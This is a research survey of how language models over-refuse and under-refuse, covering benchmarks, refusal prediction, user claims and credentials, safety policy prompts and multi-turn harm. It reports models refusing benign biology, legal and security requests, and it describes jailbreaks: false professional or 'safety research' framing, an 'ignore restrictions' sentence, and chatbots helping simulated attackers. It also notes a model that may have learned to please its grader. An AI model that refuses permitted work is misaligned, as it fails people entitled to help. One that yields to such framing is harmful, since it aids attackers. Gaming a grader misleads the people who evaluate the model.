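Kim and Kim took their alarming-sounding but harmless questions from XSTest (2023), which pairs them with harmful ones that look similar. OR-Bench later applied the idea on a larger scale. These older tests are now nearly too easy for recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of harmless XSTest requests. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

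The same study found that some apparent over-refusal comes from filters outside the model. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests before Opus 5 could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Counting stock refusal phrases can also give misleading results. Across all the requests in the study, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the rate was 20.9% when a judge read the whole reply, because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase count was too low, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse conversationally.

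*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks that extend the older tests. The simpler one, XSB, has 340 harmless requests and 240 harmful ones of 12 types. A harmless request might ask how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and its harmful counterpart replaces the lights with a person. The researchers read the replies themselves and counted both partial and full refusals.

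| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 5.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.4% | 90.9% |

The paper's text gives Qwen2-VL's refusal rate for harmless requests as 57.2%, but its breakdown by type supports a figure close to 27%. The model that refused harmful requests most often also refused harmless ones most often, so its better safety score may just reflect a greater tendency to refuse.

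The other benchmark, MS-XSB, is closer to the problem of missing information. It has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a sociology course, with 20 requests in each. Many of the requests would be unsafe on their own but are safe within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with more than 60% of them on average, while Qwen2-VL refused around 70%.

However, the test's design may have caused some of the refusals. The researchers gave the model the scenario only with the opening request. After that, the model saw just the new request and up to four of its most recent replies. By the tenth request, it could know that it was in a magical world only if those replies made that clear, so some of its refusals could be reasonable responses to a request without its context.

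Over-refusal is much more common in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) divides biological research prompts into benign, borderline and dual-use tiers. Across all models and tiers, the refusal rate was 30.2%, and three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, which the researchers had written as legitimate requests. High stakes could justify some of these refusals. If the harm *H* is enormous, the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*) is tiny, and a developer might be willing to refuse many honest biologists to stop one attacker. But stakes alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and only 51.9% of the borderline ones, because a sensible trade-off would produce more refusals as the risk increased.

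All these tests need a correct response for each request, so their designers have to decide in advance which requests are harmless. A truly ambiguous request can't be labeled this way, because a malicious user could send exactly the same text as a well-meaning researcher. Designers who count every refusal of that text as an error are assuming that no malicious user sends it.

### Predicting refusals and finding the boundary

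If a model could tell when a request was near its refusal boundary, it could pass the difficult cases to a person. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, April 2026) tested this on four models. Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation with no memory of its prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, overall and for requests whose versions got different responses.

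| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answered | Requests it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |

Accuracy can mislead here, because a model that predicts refusal too often will get many harmless requests wrong even if it can distinguish them from the others. Gondil therefore also calculated sensitivity:

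$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms would have a sensitivity of about 2, and one that guessed would have 0. Overall, the four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Llama scored 3.29, so its low accuracy came mainly from predicting refusal too often. Near the boundary, sensitivity fell to between 0.5 and 2.1.

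Across the five levels, errors peaked at level 4 ("likely harmful"), not at level 3, which Gondil called borderline. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made wrong predictions for 20.7% of level 4 requests and 9.0% of level 3 requests. The models refused only 0.3% of level 3 requests, so a prediction that they would answer was nearly always right. They refused 57% of level 4 requests, so their boundary between answering and refusing fell among these requests rather than among those that seemed borderline to a person.

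Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But the study's design alone could have produced this result. Each request had three versions, and a model responded to each version once, so its refusal rate for a request could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Repeated sampling gives a finer measure. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, published in May, search for prompts that a given model handles correctly about half the time, and they sample each prompt up to 40 times. Their method starts from a plain request and adds features that make it harder to handle correctly, such as a role-play frame. The search scores each result by

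$$1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

where *p̂* is the share of correct responses. The score is 1 when the model gets the prompt right half the time, and 0 when it always or never does. The search then favours requests and features that have scored well. For harmful requests a correct response is a refusal, and for harmless ones it is an answer, so the method can find both parts of the refusal boundary.

To compare models, Wang, Yu and Zhang use nine open models to estimate how difficult each prompt is. The probability that a model responds correctly is

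$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the prompt's difficulty. A model is at its boundary when the two are equal. Harmful and harmless requests have separate scales, with the average ability of the nine models set to 0 on each. Falcon-H1R-7B, which wasn't one of the nine, scored 3.60 on refusing harmful requests and −2.20 on answering harmless ones. For a prompt of difficulty 0 on each scale, the formula gives it a 97% chance of refusing the harmful one but only a 10% chance of answering the harmless one. Its excellent safety score comes with severe over-refusal.

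Neither study measures whether a request is ambiguous. A model can refuse a request with a clear purpose half the time because it is oddly worded, and it can refuse the question about the locked phone every time without knowing who is asking. Gondil suggests sending low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions were 98.3% accurate. But GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its errors, so most of its errors would not reach the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the text of the phone question also can't tell who is asking.

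### What the errors cost users

The worked example gives a refusal a value of 0, but people who turn to a chatbot in distress describe refusals as worse than that. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He said the model no longer seemed to be on his side, and that he began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user felt shame when a chatbot told her that a subject was inappropriate. A therapist warned that a depressed person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

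The survey results were less one-sided. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, both close to the midpoint. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, though he had a crisis centre ten minutes away. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the scenarios participants rated came mostly from online complaints, so the study shows how refusals can harm users but not how often they do.

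Answering the wrong person can hurt someone who isn't in the conversation. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about partners who use phones, trackers and shared accounts to control someone. Of the 193 questions they put to GPT-4o, 139 came from survivors or described a survivor's situation. The rest looked as if they might come from abusers, such as one about which spyware works on a recent iPhone. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on a smaller selection.

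All four chatbots could help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the potentially abusive questions. But the researchers began every question to GPT-4o and Claude with the same introduction, in which the user claimed to be a victim of abuse, so it is hard to know how either model would have responded to the spyware question alone.

Software for monitoring a child's phone can do much of what stalkerware does. The main differences are who uses it on whom and whether the person monitored has agreed. Prakash and colleagues found that models often treated parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them, and recommended them without accounting for their possible use on a partner's phone.

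Even harmless users who ask in the same words can need different answers. None of the four chatbots refused a survivor's question, but experts found 86% of the responses inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The most common safety failures included not warning survivors that an abuser might notice a change and become more dangerous. Someone whose ex-husband lives in another country can remove his tracking software today, but someone who still lives with her husband may need a safety plan first and may want to keep the software as evidence. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a summary by members of the same team, lists facts that could change the right advice, including who controls the device and whether the other person has access by consent.

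### When a clarifying question helps

A chatbot can ask the user for missing information, and several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted it to. The man who had mentioned his drinking suggested that the chatbot could say what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right. He had no reason to lie, and a truthful reply would have shown that he wasn't asking for medical advice.

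Asking the user a question can also reveal a need that the model can meet in another way. One professional considered a user who asked where to find methamphetamine. She said a clinician would ask what the person was seeking from it, and imagined that a landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug. The chatbot could then help with the rent. Clinicians also use graded questions to assess suicide risk. They ask whether someone has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts, and each answer affects how urgently they act.

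But people answer honestly only while they feel safe doing so. Another professional said that after she had to break confidentiality by calling the police to protect a client, the client might refuse to tell her anything more for fear that she would call them again. A chatbot user who expects an honest answer to end the conversation has a similar reason to hide the truth.

Malicious users have an even stronger reason to hide their purpose. Suppose, in the invented example, that the model asks all 10,000 people why they want the information. If all ten malicious users give an innocent reason, the question achieves nothing. If eight admit their purpose, the model can refuse them and give everyone else, including the other two malicious users, a full answer. This brings the average to 0.599, compared with 0.499 for partial answers without a question. But if the time and annoyance of answering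 the question take away just 0.1 for each harmless user, the average falls back to 0.499. Expecting eight of the ten to admit their purpose is also optimistic, and any of them can start a new conversation and give a better reason.

The same question can therefore be useful with one user and useless with another. Asking a survivor whether she consented to the other person's access helps her get safer advice, and a false answer would only hurt her. But a jealous husband who wants monitoring software can lie when the model asks whether his wife has agreed.

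Developers can use a system prompt to tell a model when to ask a clarifying question. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested several such instructions. The vague ones told the model to be careful with unclear requests. More explicit ones told it to ask a single question, and only if the missing information could change whether it should answer, refuse or redirect the user. Some also told it to answer clearly safe requests and refuse clearly harmful ones without asking. These rules can prevent pointless questions, but the paper found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

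A clarifying question is most useful when a false answer gains the user nothing. Suppose a user wants to unlock a phone, and the model asks whether it is theirs. A son who says it was his late father's is told how the manufacturer handles requests from bereaved relatives, who have to send in a death certificate. A thief who claims the phone is his own gets the procedure for owners, which requires an account password he doesn't have.

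## Whether added context makes refusals more reliable

Users can easily invent context, such as a son's account of whose phone he wants to unlock. A death certificate or other verified context is better evidence. Developers also add context, usually by putting safety rules into the system prompt.

Each of these makes refusals more reliable only if it reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.

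### How much a claim should count

In the invented example about identical requests, 10 of every 10,000 users were malicious, so the odds of malice were 1 to 999. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after the model learns something about the user, *e*:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid e)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{malicious})}{P(e\mid\text{harmless})}$$

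The last fraction is the frequency of *e* among malicious users divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Suppose 50% of malicious users and 10% of harmless users claim to be professionals. The fraction is 5, so the claim raises the odds to 5 to 999. Now suppose 20% of harmless users hold a credential that their employer has confirmed, but only 0.2% of malicious users do. The fraction is 0.01, so the odds fall to 1 to 99,900. The table shows the same calculation for a million users.

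| Users | Malicious | Harmless | Odds of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 to 999 |
| Those who make the claim | 500 | 99,900 | 5 to 999 |
| Those who hold the credential | 2 | 199,800 | 1 to 99,900 |

With the harms and benefits from the earlier example, the model should answer in full for up to 2 malicious users in 10,000, give a partial answer for 3 to 59, and refuse for 60 or more. The claim raises the number from 10 to about 50, so the right response is still a partial answer. The credential lowers it to 0.1, which justifies a full answer.

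Lacking a credential is very weak evidence of malice, because most harmless users don't have one either. Among users without one, the odds of malice are about 1 to 801, hardly different from the starting odds.

### What happens when attackers learn the claim

These percentages would change once people knew how the model responded. Suppose it gives full answers to anyone who claims to repair phones for a living. If all malicious users start making the claim and harmless users behave as before, the odds that someone making it is malicious rise to 10 to 999. Harmless users who want full answers may then start making it too. Once everyone does, the odds return to 1 to 999, and the claim gives no information about whether a user is malicious.

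Refusing everyone who makes the claim doesn't work for long either, because malicious users stop making it and the model then refuses only genuine repairers. A claim that anyone can easily make is useful only until attackers learn how the model treats it.

A credential is useful only while malicious users find it hard to get. If 5% of them obtained one instead of 0.2%, the odds that a holder is malicious would be 1 to 3,996, or about 2.5 in 10,000, which is slightly too high for a full answer.

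Unverified statements can give a model good grounds for suspicion, but much weaker grounds for trust, since few people have a reason to falsely admit to a harmful purpose. Suppose 20% of malicious users reveal such a purpose, while only one harmless user in 10,000 says anything similar. The odds of malice then rise to about 2 to 1, and a model should use that information even if the user revealed it earlier in the conversation. This won't catch careful attackers, who will keep their purpose to themselves.

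### Claims of authority that increase refusals

Models sometimes refuse more when a user claims a legitimate purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. These models all date from 2024, so the overall refusal rate of 12.2% is weak evidence about current models, and the comparisons between requests are more interesting.

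| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same requests with the claim removed | 13.7% |
| With offensive terms such as "exploit", but no claim | 28.7% |
| With offensive terms and a claim | 50.0% |

The comparison between the first two rows is observational. Students chose when to mention that they were on the defending team, and may have done so mainly for requests that sounded dangerous. The researchers also labelled requests by keyword, and their list included "training" and "authorized", which can appear in a request without the student vouching for anything.

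Removing the claims is a better test because it compares two versions of the same requests. Refusals fell most of the way to the rate for requests that never had a claim, which suggests that the claims caused much of the difference. However, the rewording could have changed other things too, and the numbers are small. Judging by the published percentages, roughly 130 requests contained a claim, and removing the claims prevented about 11 refusals. Only about ten requests combined a claim with offensive terms, so the 50.0% figure represents about five refusals, too few to show that a claim is especially harmful when a request already contains such terms.

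Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A claim of authorisation may cue the model to treat the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. That pattern would justify a modest increase in suspicion, as in the invented example, but not many more refusals, because 99.5% of the people making the claim in that example were harmless.

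Lawyers can run into the same problem. Some legal offices run small models on their own computers to keep case files confidential, and prompting guides recommend telling a model one's role. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested how stating a legal role affects Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Apertus 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They took 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime from OR-Bench, and added a sentence before each saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court.

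In English, these sentences raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The supreme court role usually had a larger effect than the defence lawyer role. The exception was Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without a legal role, and adding a role made no significant difference.

The effect also depended on language. Averaged over the five subjects, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 25.0% in French, but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. Llama's refusals roughly tripled in both languages.

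The researchers then gave the models 1,652 paragraphs in three languages from the factual sections of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments and asked for the key information. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused, first without the supreme-court sentence and then with it.

| Model | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 / 28.5 | 12.5 / 23.4 | 18.8 / 69.0 |
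| Apertus 8B | 0.8 / 2.5 | 1.1 / 19.3 | 1.4 / 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Llama's average over the three languages rose from 19.0% to 40.3%, and nearly four-fifths of that rise came from English. Gemma had refused more OR-Bench requests when the user claimed a legal role, but it refused almost none of these paragraphs either way. The effect is large only in some models, tasks and languages, so it isn't a general rule about small models, still less about large ones.

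It is unclear why a legal role has this effect. The models may have treated it as a jailbreak. Gemma and Apertus refused less often after an actual jailbreak, a sentence telling them to ignore their restrictions, than after the legal sentences, but this doesn't rule the explanation out, because a jailbreak can both prompt refusals and weaken them. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these requests were already close to the refusal boundary, so a small change to the prompt was enough. Some of the replies may also have been refusals to give legal advice, which the published counts don't separate from refusals over harm.

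Neither study measured how often models comply with requests they should refuse. An earlier version of the legal study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), acknowledges that the researchers didn't test how a legal role affects responses to harmful requests. A model that refuses more legitimate users who claim authority might also refuse more impostors, so these results establish a drawback without showing whether it brings any benefit.

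### Personas

Some prompts tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. Unlike a claim about the user, this persona gives no information about who is asking, so it shouldn't affect whether a request is harmful. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 such personas on 16 open models, with nine wordings of the instructions. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers sampled combinations of persona and wording at random for each text.

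Personas increased refusals in several models. When rating offensiveness, Gemma-2 9B refused 13.2% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Refusal rates also varied by persona, from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person, averaged over models and tasks.

The model and the task affected refusals more than the persona did. With personas, Llama-2 13B refused 87.4% of requests to rate offensiveness, while Llama-3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Across all models, the refusal rate averaged 14.7% for offensiveness and 1.4% for the logical task. The effect of personas also shrank in later Llama and Qwen models, though it grew between the first and second generations of Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated persona effects. Part of the remaining effect may come from how they counted refusals. They included any reply that began with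 a phrase like "as an AI", which a model has an obvious reason to use when asked to speak as a particular person.

### Context that improves judgement

People change their minds about a request when they know the circumstances. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) described a safe and an unsafe situation for each of a set of requests that look harmful. They based the descriptions on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that sharing the same information can be acceptable between some people and wrong between others. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a colleague but not with the patient's employer.

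According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark places each of 450 requests in two situations, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. The situation substantially affected their judgements (p < 0.0001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority 89.5% of the time, Llama-3 70B 86.1% and GPT-4o 77.8%.

A model that ignored the situation would give the same verdict on both versions of a request. If the human majority changed its verdict for most requests, such a model would agree with the majority only a little more than half the time. The scores therefore suggest that even these 2024 models made considerable use of the situation. Many of the remaining disagreements involved commercial models refusing requests that people accepted in safe situations. Explaining a good reason to such a model helps, but less than it would with a person.

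These models were judging requests, and a model that judges a request correctly can still give the wrong kind of reply. Newer models also respond to context when deciding whether to help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, while a control group of rules had none of these defects. The table shows how often four of the models helped, excluding requests that needed dangerous knowledge.

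| Model | Helped with control rules | Helped with defective rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok-4-fast | 8.6% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.9% |

Across all the models, they helped people get around legitimate rules in 7.1% of cases and defective rules in 40.4%. They clearly distinguished the two kinds of rule, but still failed to help in about 60% of the cases where the rule was defective. When a helpful answer required dangerous knowledge, a defective rule made less difference, raising the rate of help from 2.8% to 12.0%. That seems sensible, because a dangerous answer can do harm even if the rule is unjust.

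Both benchmarks treat the description of the situation as true, but a tenant who says their landlord bans visitors may have invented this. The results show that models can reason from context. Honest users can benefit from that ability, and users who lie about their situation can exploit it just as easily.

### False context that lowers refusals

Hung, Yang and colleagues found in *Into the Gray Zone* that a professional setting, such as chemistry, makes models more willing to give harmful answers in that field, and that a safety-research setting makes them more willing in every category of harm tested. Their full attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on seven frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The attack also used longer conversations, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the setting alone.

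The blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports the opposite effect. Its author asked four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5) to rewrite 100 harmful questions as safe ones of the same length and technical level. Some of the models refused more often when told that the work was for AI safety research.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, though, they show that context such as a mention of safety research can lead a model both to refuse someone doing harmless work and to help an attacker who claims the same purpose more skilfully.

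Users can also give a false purpose without claiming a job title. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that the refusal rate for misconduct requests was 7 percentage points lower when the user presented the aim as improving a document. A dishonest scientist might describe the task that way without meaning to trick the model.

### Evidence the user didn't write

A model could place more trust in information that someone else has checked. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) studied this with agents, which are models that use tools to act for a user. In each of 106 workplace scenarios, the model sees an action it is about to take and the available evidence, such as policies, signed approvals and audit records. It must then proceed or hold the action. Proceeding was correct in 56 scenarios and holding in the other 50.

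Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. The researchers took 13 scenarios based on public incidents and wrote a matching version of each in which the evidence cleared the action. One original resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits. In the scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people, using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. The matching version has just one notice, and separate services have signed to confirm its legal basis, the person's eligibility and the fairness of the process. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations still held it.

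Despite that failure, evidence had a large effect overall. The models went ahead in only 1.5% of the original incidents, where they lacked good evidence and should have held, but in 63.8% of the matching scenarios, where they had good evidence and should have proceeded. None of the chat studies of professional claims shows such a large improvement.

The exact error rates depend on who decides what is correct. Three human raters disagreed with some of the official labels. By their majority verdicts, the models wrongly held 41.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 0.36% of the unsafe ones. The benchmark also counts a request for human approval as a hold, although asking a manager to confirm a debt notice, for example, is often reasonable and much less disruptive than abandoning the task.

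A model may also have good reason not to rely on a signature, because the signed records in these scenarios reach it as text, which it can't distinguish from a convincing imitation. In a working system, ordinary software should check the signature and pass the result to the model through a channel that the user can't write to. Otherwise, the user could paste in a line saying that their employer has confirmed their credential, which would be no stronger evidence than the user's own claim.

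A developer can vouch for users in the system prompt. *RefusalBench* tested this with 36 of its biology prompts, a third of them benign. One system prompt told the models that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Of the other three, one gave no instructions, one asked the model to act as a careful senior researcher, and one told it to refuse whenever it was in doubt.

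The credential had little effect on the models that refused benign prompts most often. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 had refused 78.3% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused 34.0%, but across these four system prompts each model's overall refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Most of their refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's service, which evidently didn't accept the credential. This was reasonable, since any customer can write that sentence in a system prompt. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro had refused fewer than 1% of the benign prompts in the main test, so a credential could hardly have made them refuse honest researchers less often.

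The company running the service therefore usually has to be the one that grants trust to verified users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions access controls for exempting users from its biological and chemical filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, where the general-use form has extra restrictions on dual-use tasks. Arrangements like these, and programmes that verify users' identities, change which safeguards apply to a user, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to believe that user.

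### Safety rules in the prompt

Policy text avoids the problem of lying users, because the developer writes it. But it contains no information about the person asking. At best, it can help the model recognise which requests the policy covers and remind it to act accordingly.

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supplying rules to three sizes of Qwen3. One version used a short reminder not to answer questions that violated the law or the model's own policies. A longer prompt listed 21 forbidden subjects, including gambling, defamation and harm to animals. Another version automatically added three rules from a 107-rule document, chosen for their relevance to the request. In the last version, the model could decide when to look up rules.

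The table shows average results on five sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

| Model | Rules supplied | Safe replies to harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Short reminder | 77.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Model looks up rules | 92.8% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Short reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
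| Qwen3-8B | Model looks up rules | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Short reminder | 88.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Model looks up rules | 97.7% | 28.4% |

Under-refusal fell and over-refusal rose at every step. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with the longer prompts, which made the models safer than the short reminder did but also led them to match harmless requests to forbidden subjects that didn't apply. A comparison model trained on written safety rules made the same kind of mistake. When a user asked how to beat his wife at checkers, it assessed whether this was harassment and then refused to help.

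Harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones, so the loss in helpfulness can affect more requests than the gain in safety, even though the gain looks larger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious and all of them are as difficult as those in the tests. For Qwen3-4B, the short reminder would prevent about 0.12 harmful answers and cause about 65 extra refusals per 1,000 requests. Real harmless requests are mostly easier than the test requests. On XSTest, the reminder raised the same model's over-refusals only from 3.2% to 4.4%, and much of the average increase came from the hard part of OR-Bench, where they rose from 19.8% to 41.9%. Even so, adding a sentence that improves a product's safety score could easily make the product worse for most of its users.

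More targeted rules can improve refusals of harmful requests with less over-refusal. Meguimtsop and Acuna's prompt about research misconduct greatly increased refusals of harmful requests, with only a small rise in over-refusal. It covered a single kind of harm, and the models could already recognise most cases of it when asked. A general list gives the model many more ways to mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* similarly reports that extensive safety codes made models less helpful and didn't consistently make them safer, and that training on simple rules with example cases worked better.

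Wang and colleagues also trained their models to consult the rules more selectively. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B gave safe replies to 98.9% of harmful requests and refused 6.0% of harmless ones, the same over-refusal rate as with no rules. That rate is an average over five test sets with different results. On the hard part of OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from the original 19.8% to 6.0%, but on the other four sets the trained model still refused more harmless requests than the original. Its harmless training examples came from the larger OR-Bench collection, which may explain why it did well on that test. The program that graded the final answers had also supplied rewards during training, so the model may have learned to give answers that this particular program rates highly.

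Commercial developers also use policy text. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude's website made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. This result concerns only under-refusal. Policy text can also encourage a model to answer. Anthropic's published instructions tell Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm, not when a request is merely edgy or hypothetical.

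Instructions like these let a developer adjust how readily a model refuses, which is useful when the model is too strict or too lenient for a particular product. Most of these results fit the earlier finding that system prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The misconduct prompt is a partial exception, because it helped models act on a distinction they could already make.

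### What to trust for what

More stated context does not always make refusals more reliable. A developer should train a model to take admissions of harmful intent seriously and to give little weight to job titles, whether they make a request seem safer or more suspicious. Honest details about a user's situation are still useful when they change which answer would help, as they do for someone living with an abusive partner. But a model shouldn't rely on such details to justify an answer that would be dangerous if they were false.

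Policy text usually reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal. The increase is smallest when the rules cover a specific harm that the model can already recognise. Developers can measure the increase only by testing the rules on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Verified context seems most likely to reduce both errors, because malicious users can't easily supply it. Current agents use it substantially but still hold back many actions that the evidence has shown to be acceptable. A greater limitation is that most chatbot users have never verified anything about themselves except perhaps an email address. When one of them asks how to get into a locked phone, the model can't tell whether they own it, so it has to choose an answer that would be acceptable to give a thief.

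## Harm spread over a conversation or a series of tool actions

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his wife wants to leave him, then that he will never let her go, and a few messages later asks how to find out where a phone is. Parents and people who have lost their phones ask that last question every day, so only someone who had read the earlier messages could tell that this time it was dangerous.

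A language model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so it has the information needed to recognize harm spread over several messages. But it may not have learned to use the earlier messages. If the harm in nearly all its training examples lies in the final message, a rule based only on that message fits those examples just as well as a rule based on the whole conversation. Many refusal datasets, including AdvBench and XSTest, consist of single requests.

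### How evidence builds up

In the invented example about identical requests, the odds of malice started at 1 to 999, and refusing was right only if at least 60 users in 10,000 were malicious. Now suppose a conversation has four messages, and malicious users are four times as likely as harmless ones to send each of them. A safeguard that judges each message separately goes back to the starting odds every time and multiplies them by 4, so its estimate stays at about 40 in 10,000 and it never refuses. A safeguard that reads the messages together keeps the odds from the earlier messages and multiplies them by 4 with each new one.

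| Messages read together | Odds of malice | Malicious users in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 999 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 to 999 | 158 |
| 3 | 64 to 999 | 602 |
| 4 | 256 to 999 | 2,040 |

This safeguard would refuse from the second message on. The calculation exaggerates the benefit because it treats each message as independent evidence. A novelist researching a murder might send all four, and anyone who has sent three is more likely to send the fourth, whatever their purpose. Even with these favorable numbers, about four in five of the people who send all four messages are harmless.

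### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten chatbots that it ran with CNN. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers used two accounts to pose as 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They wrote 18 scenarios about school attacks, assassinations and bombings.

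Each scenario had four messages, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot. The figure of 72 is consistent with 18 scenarios with two practical questions each, asked twice.

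The table shows the percentage of replies that assisted the user. Most of the figures come from the report's key findings, which the blog Collecting My Thoughts reproduces in its post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

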